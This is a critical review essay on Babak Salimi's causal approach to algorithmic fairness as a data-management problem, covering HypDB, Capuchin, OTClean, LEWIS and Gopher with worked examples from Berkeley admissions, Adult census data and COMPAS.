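# Babak Salimi's work on responsible data management and how it has been received

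## Why Salimi treats unfair algorithms as a database problem

Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in decisions that computers make or inform, such as whom a bank lends to or whom an employer interviews. The most popular remedies adjust the learning algorithm. Babak Salimi, a data scientist at the University of California, San Diego, starts with the records the algorithm learns from. He argues that these records often contain the unfairness before any learning begins, and that the tools for finding and removing it come from two older fields. One is data management, the study of how to store, query and clean large collections of records. The other is causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations.

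Salimi says he completed a doctorate in 2016 at Carleton University under Leopoldo Bertossi, an authority on inconsistent databases. He then worked with Dan Suciu in the database group at the University of Washington before moving to San Diego.

In his doctoral work, Salimi studied causes in a narrow sense, as the database records that bring about a query's answer. In *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back*, Bertossi and Salimi (2015) call a record an actual cause if the answer remains after some set of other records (possibly empty) is deleted, but is lost when this record is deleted too. If the smallest such set has k records, the record's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), so a record whose deletion alone removes the answer has a responsibility of 1.

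Bertossi and Salimi connected the causes of query answers to database repair, a long-standing problem in database theory. Repairing a database means changing it as little as possible so that it satisfies its integrity constraints, which are rules its contents must follow, such as that no employee has two birth dates. In their small example, one table marks certain items, another links pairs of items, and the constraint forbids links between marked items. Two links break the rule, and both involve the same item. The smallest repair is to delete the record that marks that item, and this record has responsibility 1 for the answer to the query "are any marked items linked?" Methods for computing repairs can therefore be used to compute causes, and vice versa.

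Salimi kept using this framework at Washington, but he used the word "cause" in a different sense. In Bertossi's sense, a record can cause a query answer regardless of what happened outside the database. In his later work, Salimi asks whether a person's sex influences what a university or an employer decides about them, and deleting records cannot answer that question without further assumptions.

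### The Berkeley admissions figures

Salimi's papers use graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973 to illustrate the difficulty. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). The papers also repeat the familiar but false story that someone sued the university over the gap. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2022), a blog post, cites an interview in which the statistician Peter Bickel recalled only that an associate dean thought a lawsuit was possible.

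Sex is the protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic that should not improperly influence a decision. A definition of fairness is associational if it compares only observed rates between groups. The simplest, demographic parity, requires the same admission rate for both sexes, or P(O = 1 | S = 1) = P(O = 1 | S = 0), where O is the outcome and S is the protected attribute. Berkeley did not meet it, because its rates for men and women differed by almost ten percentage points.

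In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that the university had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if men and women had been admitted at equal rates. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had admitted significantly too few women, a combined shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly too few men, a combined shortfall of 64. Individual departments therefore didn't explain the overall shortfall, which arose because women had applied disproportionately to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. When Bickel and colleagues recomputed the expected numbers from each department's own admission rate, they found that the university had admitted about 60 more women than expected.

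This kind of reversal between the whole and its parts is called Simpson's paradox. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give figures for the six largest departments, where the pattern is starker than on the campus as a whole. Their counts can also be used to calculate the share of women among each department's applicants.

| Department | Women's share of applicants | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men |
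|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 82% | 62% |
| B | 4% | 68% | 63% |
| C | 65% | 34% | 37% |
| D | 47% | 35% | 33% |
| E | 67% | 24% | 28% |
| F | 48% | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 41% | 30% | 45% |

Outside department A, an applicant's sex does little to predict admission once the department is known. If two variables carry no information at all about each other once a third is known, they are called conditionally independent. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, can explain this independence. If one arrow runs from sex to department and another from department to admission, with none directly from sex to admission, then sex and admission will correlate across the university but not within a department.

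The graph also supports questions about interventions. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, rather than observing that it has that value. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) show why this difference matters with a coin example in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*. In one process, the coin flip determines Z, X copies Z, and Y copies X, so forcing X to 0 always makes Y equal 0. In the other, the flip determines Y, X copies Y, and Z copies X, so forcing X to 0 has no effect on Y, which is still 0 half the time. Without an intervention, all three values agree on every trial and both processes produce the same data, so a table of observations cannot be used to tell them apart. The graph's arrows have to come from another source, or from assumptions strong enough to recover them.

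The Berkeley result also rests on assumptions. Bickel and colleagues assumed that men and women applying to the same discipline were equally qualified, because they had no practical way to check. The gap is fair only if it is legitimate for sex to affect admission through choice of department. A reader who thinks earlier schooling steered women away from mechanical engineering may accept every number in the table and still object to the outcome.

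### Why comparing rates is not enough for him

Salimi, Howe and Suciu use two invented colleges to challenge an obvious reply to the Berkeley case, which is to compare admission rates department by department. Each college has departments A and B and admits men and women at the same overall rate.

In the first college, both departments choose applicants by their hobbies, which track sex. Department A accepts 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones, and department B does the opposite. The overall rate is 32% for both sexes, so the college satisfies demographic parity even though its admissions are unfair. In the second college, both departments admit exactly the well-qualified applicants, who make up half of each sex. Department A accepts all of its male applicants and 80% of its female ones, while B accepts 44.4% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones. Both departments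 look biased against women but aren't, because applicants' choice of department depends on their qualifications as well as their sex, so the men and women who apply to the same department are not equally qualified.

Both colleges have equal rates overall and unequal rates within departments, so neither test can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires knowing how each college reaches its decisions. This example is the strongest part of Salimi's case, and I think it refutes any claim that rates alone identify discrimination. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show how often real institutions resemble the second college.

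His other argument draws on the public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial system made by Northpointe that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica assembled records on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged 44.9% of African-Americans and 23.5% of white people. Among those who did, it missed 28.0% of African-Americans and 47.7% of white people. The scores therefore violated equalized odds, which requires both error rates to match across groups. Northpointe replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants with a high-risk score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

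Both sides had their arithmetic right. Alexandra Chouldechova had proved that the two standards conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, and Salimi and colleagues reproduce the argument. Let p be a group's base rate, FP and FN its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then within each group

FP / (1 − FN) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

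Equalized odds makes the left side the same for both groups, and predictive parity does the same for the last factor. If a predictor satisfies both and raises some false alarms, p / (1 − p) must also match, which means the groups have equal base rates.

Equal error rates can conflict with equal accuracy among the people flagged. Suppose a predictor misses 20% of people who reoffend and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. In a group of 100 where 50 people reoffend, it flags 40 of them and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are correct. In a group of 100 where 20 reoffend, it flags 16 of them and 16 others, so half of its flags are correct.

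Salimi takes the conflict as a reason to define fairness by causes. But the proof shows only that nobody can meet both standards at once, and a causal definition also requires a choice about which routes of influence to permit. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) leaves that choice to the user.

### HypDB: rewriting an analyst's query

The first full system built on these ideas predates the fairness papers and had a broader purpose. In *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu examined online analytical processing, the summary queries that business analysts run on large databases. An analyst who wants to know whether one airline causes more delays than another typically averages delays by airline, which measures only an association. They generated 1,000 random comparisons of this kind from flight records. Among those that showed a significant difference between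 carriers, correction removed the significant difference in more than 10% and reversed the trend in 20% of cases.

Their system, HypDB, takes such a query and tests it, corrects it and explains the correction. The worked case on fairness uses Adult, a table of 48,842 US census records that researchers on algorithmic bias have used heavily. The analyst's query is one line of SQL, the standard database language:

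`SELECT avg(Income) FROM AdultData GROUP BY Gender`

Income here is 1 for people earning over $50,000 and 0 for everyone else. The query returns 11% for women and 30% for men. Earlier papers had reported these figures as evidence of discrimination.

HypDB first discards columns that would confuse the analysis, such as identifiers and columns that duplicate one another. It then searches for confounders, which influence both the grouping attribute and the outcome, and mediators, which lie on a path from one to the other. Learning the whole causal graph would take too long for an interactive tool, so HypDB runs conditional independence tests only in the neighbourhood of the query's attributes. For the Adult dataset, it identifies marital status, education, occupation and several other variables.

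HypDB then checks the query for bias. Salimi and his coauthors call a query unbiased if the confounders have the same distribution in both groups, as they would in a randomized experiment. For direct effects, the mediators must match too. HypDB measures how far the groups are from matching with mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent, and then estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that large. The usual method reshuffles the records many times, which is slow, so HypDB instead draws random tables of counts with the same row and column totals. The query fails this check because men and women in the Adult data differ sharply on these variables.

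The system then rewrites the SQL. The new query groups people into blocks with the same values for all the confounders, drops any block containing only one sex, averages income for each sex within each block, and combines the averages, weighting each block by its size. This estimates the total effect of sex through every path. A second version estimates the direct effect by also giving men and women the same mix of mediators. The total-effect query returns 23% for women and 25% for men, and the direct-effect query returns 10% and 11%.

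Last, HypDB ranks the variables by responsibility, a term from Salimi's doctoral work that has a new formula here. A variable's score is how much of the dependence between sex and the other variables disappears after conditioning on it, scaled so that the scores sum to 1. Marital status scores 0.58, education scores 0.13, and no other variable scores above 0.07. The scores measure the mismatch between the groups, so 0.58 is not a share of the income gap. A finer ranking points to a specific combination of values, married men with high incomes.

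That combination led Salimi and colleagues to a defect in the data. The Adult dataset contains more married men than married women, and its income column follows the adjusted gross income on tax forms. Couples can file jointly, so the figure for a married person could be household income. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is inconsistent and unfit for investigating gender discrimination. The result is striking because the tool has no information about tax law, and it supports the data-quality view better than the corrected percentages do.

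Those percentages deserve some suspicion. HypDB assumes that the data include all the direct causes of the grouping attribute, and that at least two of those causes have no arrow between them in the causal graph. It is hard to think of anything in a census table that causes a person's sex. If nothing does, intervening on sex gives the same result as observing it, and the total effect should equal the raw gap of 19 points, not two. Salimi and his coauthors acknowledge that Adult does not meet the assumptions for causal conclusions, and their 2019 paper reports only the direct effect. It calls that effect "not significant", although the original test put the p-value of the one-point difference below 0.004, which makes the difference small but statistically significant.

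In a table of Berkeley applicants, HypDB identifies department as the only source of bias, and the rewritten query gives admission rates of 32% for women and 27% for men. Salimi and his co-authors again warn against interpreting the result as causal, because the records don't include the applicants' qualifications.

### From a tool to a research program

By 2019 Salimi, Howe and Suciu were calling algorithmic fairness "fundamentally a data management problem". Their paper appeared in a bulletin for database researchers and reads as an invitation to work on the problem. It expresses a fairness requirement as an integrity constraint. A missing arrow in a causal graph implies a conditional independence, which a table either satisfies or violates. Researchers can't change how an employer made its past decisions, but they can change the table so that it satisfies the condition, which is a form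 of database repair.

The rest of the paper extends the idea to other stages in the life of a dataset. Filtering rows can introduce bias into data that had none, as the second college illustrates, so the authors propose rewriting the filter until its result meets the fairness constraint. Programs that label training data automatically, by combining rough rules and crowd workers' answers, weight their sources by accuracy without accounting for bias. Records of where data came from could help trace a violated constraint to its origin, and the authors list Salimi's doctoral work on causes and responsibility among the available techniques. These were mostly proposals, and the authors could demonstrate only two systems, HypDB and Capuchin, both on Adult.

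Salimi's talks from this period present the same material as a single subject, but their emphasis gradually changes. The abstract in the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Babak Salimi Presentation*, from his time at Washington, combines a new definition of fairness, the repair of training data and query rewriting. In September 2020, after he moved to San Diego, he added discrimination in data spread over several linked tables and methods for explaining the decisions of opaque algorithms, according to Naver Labs Europe's *Causal Algorithmic Fairness and Transparency* (2020). The December abstract, UC San Diego's *Causal Inference for Responsible Data Science* (2020), also has explanation in place of query rewriting.

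The broadest statement of this view came with a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty. *Babak Salimi Receives NSF CAREER Award* (O'Merry, 2024) describes a project that sorts bias into three categories from data quality management: consistency, completeness and accuracy. In ordinary usage, data are consistent if they obey their integrity constraints, complete if nothing relevant is missing, and accurate if the recorded values are true. Unfair past decisions can then appear as violated constraints. Selection bias, which arises when some people or cases are more likely than others to enter the data, is a failure of completeness. Recording a household's income as one person's is a failure of accuracy.

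In O'Merry's account, the project's hypothesis is that many of the problems people blame on algorithms stem directly from the underlying data. This is an empirical claim, and neither the proof about COMPAS nor the Adult example measures how often data is the source. Zhu and Salimi put the point more firmly in *Overcoming Data Biases* (2024), a review from the same year, writing that traditional remedies often miss the root causes and produce models that only look fair.

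The project has four aims. Salimi plans to develop cleaning methods that enforce statistical constraints as well as the usual logical ones, and a common framework for correcting many kinds of bias together. He also wants to trace a model's unexpected results back to the step in data collection or processing that produced them. Finally, because some defects can't be repaired, he wants to calculate how much uncertainty they leave in a decision.

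## Repairing training data so that a classifier learned from it is fair

HypDB corrects queries but does not change the data, so it does not help a classifier, a program that learns from past records how to sort new cases. *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) presents Capuchin, a system that changes those records before the classifier learns from them.

Hiding the protected attribute from a classifier is not enough to make it fair, because the attribute can often be inferred from other columns. Amazon's engineers found this with a résumé-scoring system that they trained on ten years of the company's recruiting data. The system favoured men, so they edited it to ignore gender, but they couldn't rule out that it would discriminate in other ways and abandoned the project in 2017.

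A Capuchin user names the protected attribute and the outcome, then marks some of the other attributes as admissible, meaning that the protected attribute may influence the outcome through them. The rest are inadmissible. Capuchin adds and deletes rows to remove any influence that does not pass through an admissible attribute. Any learning algorithm can then use the repaired table.

### What counts as fair

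The definition starts with an intervention on the protected attribute S and on some set K of other attributes. A process with outcome O is K-fair if, for every outcome o and every setting k,

P(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k)).

A process is K-fair if, once someone fixes the attributes in K from outside, switching the protected attribute S doesn't change how often each outcome occurs. It is justifiably fair if it is K-fair for every K that contains all the admissible attributes. Fixing the admissible attributes blocks the permitted routes from S to the outcome, so any remaining effect of S is forbidden. K may also contain inadmissible attributes, because forbidden effects can cancel out. For example, a college that favours men with one hobby and women with another might appear to treat them equally until someone fixes the hobby.

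In both invented colleges from the previous section, department is the only admissible attribute. The first college, which admits by hobby, fails the definition because it would admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women if someone assigned every applicant to department A.

In the second college, department A admits 10 of 10 men and 40 of 50 women, while department B admits 40 of 90 men and 10 of 50 women. (The paper later gives the men's rate in department A as 20%, but by the table's figures it is 100%.) Both departments admit all the qualified applicants and no others, and half of each sex is qualified, so assigning everyone to either department would admit 50% of the men and 50% of the women. The college is therefore justifiably fair.

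The definition applies to groups rather than individuals, and it considers only recorded attributes. Salimi and colleagues describe a college that in effect flips a hidden coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. The process meets the definition because half of each sex gets in, even though every applicant would have had the opposite result if they had been of the other sex. It would not meet the definition if the data included the coin flip.

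### The condition that Capuchin enforces

Checking the definition directly requires the causal graph, which analysts seldom have. Capuchin instead relies on a condition that they can check in the table. The training label, which is the recorded decision the classifier learns to predict, must be independent of the protected and inadmissible attributes once the admissible ones are known.

Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on such a table is justifiably fair if it uses all the admissible attributes and is "reasonable", meaning that its predictions match the label's frequencies in the data. Under the condition, these frequencies depend only on the admissible attributes, so the predictions do too. Setting the admissible attributes then determines the probability of each prediction, regardless of the graph's other arrows. The user therefore only has to sort the attributes into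 two lists, although this requires judging which influences are legitimate.

The condition is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. In the second college, the user has listed only department as admissible, so qualifications are inadmissible, but they completely determine who gets in. The condition therefore fails even though the table is fair, and Capuchin would repair the table by removing the influence of qualifications.

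The original college admitted 50 of the 100 men who applied and 50 of the 100 women. Capuchin's simplest method would give everyone in a department the same chance of admission, 50 in 60 for department A and 50 in 140 for B. The expected number of men admitted would then fall to about 40 (10 × 50/60 + 90 × 50/140), and the number of women would rise to about 60.

The user can prevent this by marking qualifications as admissible too. The table then meets the condition without changes, because sex carries no further information about admission once qualifications are known. But this works only if the table includes qualifications, and the Berkeley records didn't.

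A simpler way to guarantee justifiable fairness is to train the classifier on the admissible attributes alone. Salimi and colleagues object that this reduces accuracy and doesn't help someone who has to publish the whole table. The second objection is sound. The first is weaker, because the inadmissible attributes add nothing to a prediction after an exact repair. A classifier that uses them should therefore be no more accurate than one trained without them, and any gain in accuracy has to come from an incomplete repair.

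### One repair by hand

Capuchin splits the data into groups of rows with the same admissible values, such as all applicants to one department, and repairs each group separately. The paper's worked example has a group of seven rows with letters for values. Here the letters stand for two hobbies and two decisions.

| Version of the group | Chess, admitted | Chess, rejected | Rowing, admitted | Rowing, rejected | Rows added or deleted |
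|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| The paper's repair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Deleting both rowers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Product of the totals | 3.57 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.57 | fractional |
| Closest rank-one table | 3.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.80 | fractional |

Hobby and decision are independent if the ratio of admissions to rejections is the same for both hobbies. The two-by-two table of counts then has rank one, meaning each row is a multiple of the other. They are not independent in the original data, where the ratio is 3 to 2 for chess players and 2 to 0 for rowers. An independent version replaces each count with its row total times its column total, divided by the number of applicants. Five of the seven applicants play chess and five were admitted, so the number of admitted chess players becomes 5 × 5 / 7, or about 3.57.

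The paper's repair deletes one admitted chess player and one admitted rower, and adds a rejected rower. The result is independent, so the repair is valid, but it isn't minimal. Deleting both rowers would also achieve independence with only two changes, though it would remove every rower from the group.

Capuchin's treatment of duplicates is a separate source of unnecessary changes. The database rule it uses applies to tables without duplicate rows, so Capuchin numbers the copies of each row and requires the number, as well as the hobby, to be independent of the decision, which is a stronger condition. For example, a group with one admission and two rejections for each hobby already satisfies independence. But only the rejections have a second copy, so the numbered table breaks the rule and Capuchin would change rows unnecessarily. This group is a counterexample to a theorem in the extended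 version of the paper, where Salimi and colleagues state that the procedure yields a minimal repair.

One of Capuchin's two main methods for real tables translates the repair into a MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy every "hard" requirement and as many "soft" ones as it can. Each existing row, and each new row that could be formed by recombining existing ones, gets a true-or-false variable for whether it appears in the repaired table. A typical hard requirement is that a table with an admitted chess player and a rejected rower must also have a rejected chess player. The soft requirements are to keep every existing row and add no new ones.

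The other method, matrix factorization, works on the counts and finds the rank-one table with the smallest squared differences from the original, as in the last line above. A quicker variant, independent coupling, uses the product of the totals.

### The 2019 experiments

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult census data and the Broward County records from the COMPAS dispute. To measure bias, they compared people with the same admissible attributes and divided one group's odds of a favourable prediction by the other's. A ratio of 1 indicates no bias.

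For the Adult dataset, they treated attributes such as working hours, occupation, age and education as admissible. They treated marital status as inadmissible, partly because the income column can hold a couple's joint income. They split the 48,000 rows into training and test data in five ways, repaired only the training data, and trained three kinds of classifier.

Every repair method reduced the measured bias for every classifier. A MaxSAT run with only a small fraction of the hard requirements removed almost half of the bias and lowered accuracy by 1%. The repairs reduced bias about as much as dropping sex and marital status, but kept accuracy much higher. Salimi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to enforcing the condition only approximately, which fits the argument that an exact repair does not have this advantage. In most cases the remaining bias was not statistically significant,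 and it generally favoured women.

For the Broward County data, Salimi and his colleagues treated prior convictions, severity of the charge and age as admissible, so the repair addressed only the direct influence of race. All the methods again reduced the bias, but this time matrix factorization and independent coupling did better than MaxSAT. With few admissible attributes, the groups are large and MaxSAT's list of hard requirements grows very long.

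The extended version also applies the measure to the COMPAS scores. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.7 to 0.9 for recorded reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for the scores. Salimi and colleagues conclude that COMPAS overestimated the odds of reoffending by a factor of nearly two and that its scores are highly biased. They note that they couldn't see which inputs COMPAS used, so information missing from their table may explain part of the gap.

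They then compared Capuchin with two earlier methods that change the data to achieve demographic parity. Feldman and colleagues' method adjusts each attribute until its distribution is the same in both groups. Calmon and colleagues' method randomly alters attributes and labels, while limiting how much any record can change. On a simplified version of Adult, all the methods greatly reduced the measured bias, and Capuchin's classifiers were the most accurate. On simplified COMPAS data, the two earlier methods achieved demographic parity but increased the bias among people with similar records, though not always significantly. All the Capuchin methods were more accurate than Calmon's, and all except MaxSAT were more accurate than Feldman's.

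This comparison favours Capuchin because Salimi and colleagues devised the measure of bias themselves and applied the two rival methods only to training data. Both of those methods are designed to transform the test data as well.

### What the guarantee assumes

Capuchin enforces one independence condition at a time and works on discrete data, so the user has to sort continuous values such as income into bins. Its fairness guarantee also requires the classifier to reproduce the label's frequencies closely, and real classifiers only approximate them.

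New cases must also resemble the repaired data, in that people with the same admissible attributes must have the same mix of protected and inadmissible attributes in both. Independent coupling preserves this mix exactly, so test data need only resemble the original training data. MaxSAT and matrix factorization preserve it only approximately, which weakens their guarantee, although Salimi and colleagues found that they balanced accuracy and fairness better. Selection bias can violate this assumption for any method, and the extended version leaves that problem to future work.

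A large benchmark, *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2021), challenged some of these assumptions. It compared 18 variants of 13 methods, including MaxSAT and matrix-factorization variants of Capuchin, on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. Salimi was a co-author, so this was not an independent test of Capuchin.

Both variants improved the benchmark's causal measure on all three datasets, whereas methods based on associational definitions often made it worse. That measure was the total effect of the protected attribute on the prediction, including influence through admissible attributes. None of the benchmark's five fairness measures matches justifiable fairness, so the result is encouraging but does not directly test whether Capuchin achieves it.

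The other results are less favourable. Capuchin and the other causal methods took much longer to run than most of the alternatives. Salimi and colleagues had recommended repairing data because the repair doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. But when Islam and colleagues paired each data-repair method with five classifiers on the Adult dataset, the balance of accuracy and fairness varied considerably between classifiers.

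Islam and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into 50% of African-Americans' records and 10% of everyone else's in the COMPAS training data, for example by swapping age with prior convictions. In most cases accuracy fell by 5 to 10% for methods that change the data or the learning algorithm. Methods that adjust only the finished predictions were less affected, though on clean data they were usually 2 to 5% less accurate than the others. This is a difficulty for a research program that treats bias as a data-quality problem, because ordinary errors in the records can make a fairness repair fail. Islam and colleagues suggest combining fairness repairs with repairs of ordinary errors.

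### OTClean: changing values instead of rows

A later system that Salimi also co-authored, *OTClean* (Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues, 2024), moves in that direction. It edits values within rows to preserve the overall distribution of the data, rather than trying to add and delete as few rows as possible. The user gives each kind of edit a weight, and OTClean keeps the weighted total as low as it can. The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change.

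In a small example, the records (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,0) have two yes-or-no attributes that should be independent. Changing one of the two identical records to (1,1) would make them so, but a fixed rule has to treat identical records alike. OTClean therefore learns a random rule, which here changes each (1,0) to (1,1) with probability one half. On a large table with the same proportions, this makes the attributes very close to independent.

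Finding the exact rule that changes the data least is too slow for large problems. OTClean's faster algorithm alternates between finding a way to reach a target distribution with little change to the data and adjusting the target to satisfy the independence condition. The adjustment uses the same rank-one factorization as Capuchin. Pirhadi and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but not that it finds the repair that changes the data least.

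When used for fairness, OTClean makes the protected attribute independent of the inadmissible attributes, given the admissible ones, and leaves the label unchanged. A classifier that doesn't use the protected attribute directly can then learn from the inadmissible attributes without picking up extra information about sex or race. This keeps more information than Capuchin's condition, which removes everything the inadmissible attributes could contribute. OTClean would still alter the second college's records, because all the men who applied to department A are qualified and only 80% of the women are.

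In tests on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, classifiers trained on data repaired by OTClean were at least as fair as those trained on Capuchin's repairs, and they ranked cases more accurately. On one of the datasets, the classifier from Capuchin's MaxSAT method did no better than guessing. OTClean was usually slower. On Adult, it took over 1,200 seconds, compared with 66 for Capuchin's matrix factorization method and 700 for its MaxSAT method.

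The 2024 paper also treated prior convictions and age in COMPAS as inadmissible attributes, whereas the 2019 paper had treated both as admissible. The two sets of COMPAS results therefore concern different questions about the same defendants.

Pirhadi and colleagues also used OTClean for ordinary data cleaning. They added errors to data on cars and on Boston house prices that created false correlations, such as one between a car's number of doors and its overall rating. Models trained on the damaged data got worse as the errors increased, while models trained on the cleaned data performed almost as well as those trained on the original data. OTClean was less successful when values were missing for reasons connected with the values themselves, and it did worse as more values were missing. Like Capuchin, it handles only discrete data and one independence condition at a time.

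## Explaining bias and measuring the effect of data that cannot be repaired

Capuchin and OTClean suit users who already know which influences to remove. Often, though, people first notice a problem when a model makes a decision they can't explain, such as rejecting a loan application. For these cases, Salimi and his collaborators built LEWIS, which explains decisions in terms of people's attributes, and Gopher, which explains a model's bias in terms of the records it was trained on.

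### LEWIS: which attributes made the difference

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) describes a system called LEWIS. It needs only an algorithm's inputs and outputs, so it can examine proprietary algorithms. LEWIS is named after the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causes through counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different.

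It gives each attribute X two main scores. Let o be a favourable decision and o′ an unfavourable one, let x be a better value of X and x′ a worse one, and let k describe the people in question. Then

necessity = P(decision would be o′ if X were x′ | X = x, O = o, k)

sufficiency = P(decision would be o if X were x | X = x′, O = o′, k).

Necessity is the chance that someone who got the decision they wanted would have been refused if the value had been worse, and sufficiency is the chance that someone who was refused would have got the decision they wanted if the value had been better.

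Galhotra and colleagues illustrate the scores with a loan model trained on German credit records. The model rejected an applicant they call Maeve. The purpose of her loan had a sufficiency of 28%, meaning that the model would have approved the loan with that probability if she had wanted the money for furniture. The model approved another applicant, Irrfan, whose credit history had a necessity of 53%, meaning that a worse history would have led to rejection with that probability.

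Estimating these scores requires more from the data than estimating the effect of an ordinary intervention. Sufficiency concerns only people who had the worse value and were refused, rather than the whole population covered by P(O = o | do(X = x)). It also depends on how the same person would fare in two situations, only one of which ever happens.

For example, suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with a good credit history and 50% of those with a poor one, and nothing else influences both history and approval. If 100 applicants with good histories had poor ones instead, approvals would fall from 80 to 50. If a good history never hurts an applicant's chances, exactly 30 of the 80 owe their approval to it, so its necessity is 37.5%. Similarly, the lender rejects 50 of every 100 applicants with poor histories, and 30 of those 50 would be approved if they had good ones, so the sufficiency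 of a good history is 60%.

The assumption that a better value never hurts is called monotonicity. Without it, as many as 50 of the 80 could lose their approval while 20 other people gained approval, so the necessity could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. Galhotra and colleagues prove general bounds like these, and exact formulas for the monotone case.

Both results require a causal graph and a representative sample of the population. The graph shows which confounders to adjust for, and the data must include them. Without a graph, LEWIS assumes no confounding and monotonicity. The scores then measure correlations among similar people, which are causal only if those assumptions are true. Galhotra and colleagues reply that rival methods rely on comparable assumptions that are often unstated.

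The exact formulas also require that the attributes held fixed not be effects of X. LEWIS's scores for a single person hold fixed everything recorded about that person, so the condition fails when X is an attribute such as age, which influences savings and employment. The scores for individuals are therefore less well justified than those for groups.

Galhotra and colleagues checked the scores on synthetic credit data, where they could calculate the right answers. Age and sex influenced the outcome only through account status and savings. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs, gave age and sex scores close to zero, while LEWIS's scores were close to the truth. In a second test, age sometimes had the opposite of its usual effect. The estimates stayed within 5% of the truth as long as fewer than a quarter of the people approved at the less favorable age would have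 been rejected at the more favorable one. The researchers had no right answers for real data, so they judged those explanations by intuition and earlier studies.

LEWIS can also recommend what a rejected applicant should change. The user lists the attributes a person can act on and the effort needed to change each, and LEWIS finds the combination of changes that reaches a chosen sufficiency with the least effort. For 1,000 rejected cases in the synthetic data, every recommendation had a sufficiency above 0.9 and required the least possible effort.

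### Gopher: which training records are responsible

A developer who learns that a model relies on sex and marital status still doesn't know why. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, look for the reason in the training data. Their system, Gopher, searches for a group of records that makes the model more biased and has a short description, such as "women aged 45 or over". A group's responsibility is the fraction of the bias that disappears when the developer retrains the model without that group.

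Retraining the model for every possible group would take too long, so Gopher estimates the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, or prediction error, over n records. At that minimum, the pulls of the individual records balance. Removing a record z upsets the balance slightly, and the parameters shift by approximately

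(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the record's loss, which measures how strongly the record influences the parameters and in which direction. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and the parameters move further in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying the shift in the parameters by the gradient of the bias gives the estimated change in bias. Adding up these estimates for a group ignores interactions between its members, so Gopher uses a second-order formula that includes some of these interactions.

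The search begins with single conditions, such as "female", and discards any that cover too few records, for instance under 5%. Adding a condition can never make a group larger, so discarding a small group also rules out all its subgroups. The search then joins conditions in pairs and continues with longer combinations, keeping a combination only if its responsibility exceeds that of both patterns it joins. Gopher ranks the remaining patterns by responsibility divided by their share of the data, and skips any that overlap heavily with a pattern already on the list.

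A logistic regression model trained on the German credit data favoured older applicants. Gopher's top explanation for this bias was the records of women aged 45 or over, which made up 5% of the training data. Removing those records reduced the gap in favourable predictions between age groups by 55.2%. The search took 18 seconds.

Pradhan and colleagues found that the older customers in Gopher's top groups were mostly labelled as good risks. Those labels could be wrong, or these customers could really have been more reliable, and Gopher can't distinguish the two. The researchers suggest combining Gopher with error-detection tools or records of where the data came from.

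Gopher can also look for one change to apply to every record in a group. The change it found for the older women, recording them as men under 45, reduced the bias by 42%. This helps to identify the attributes involved, but it would not be acceptable as a correction of the records.

The results were weaker for a neural network trained on the Adult census data. Influence functions work best when the loss has a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks often lack. Here they greatly underestimated the effect of removing records. Gopher's first explanation covered 7.9% of the data and accounted for 12% of the bias.

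Gopher's list of three patterns leaves out married people, about 47% of the data, although Pradhan and colleagues note that removing them would eliminate almost all the bias. They say this group ranked low because of its size, but poor influence estimates are a likelier reason. By their own figures, a group that size with nearly all the responsibility would score about 2, higher than any of the three listed patterns (1.5, 1.8 and 0.8). The omission matters because HypDB had traced the defect in Adult's income column to married people.

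### From repairs to possible worlds

Some harmful data errors can't be fixed even after they are found. *Navigating Data Errors in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Salimi and Schelter, 2025), a tutorial at the database conference SIGMOD, first covers how to find the most damaging errors and trace them through a pipeline, the series of steps from raw data to prediction. Its last part covers learning from data that remain imperfect. It gives three reasons not to repair everything: repairs can require too many resources, they can add new errors, and a clean-looking table can give the false impression that the problem has gone.

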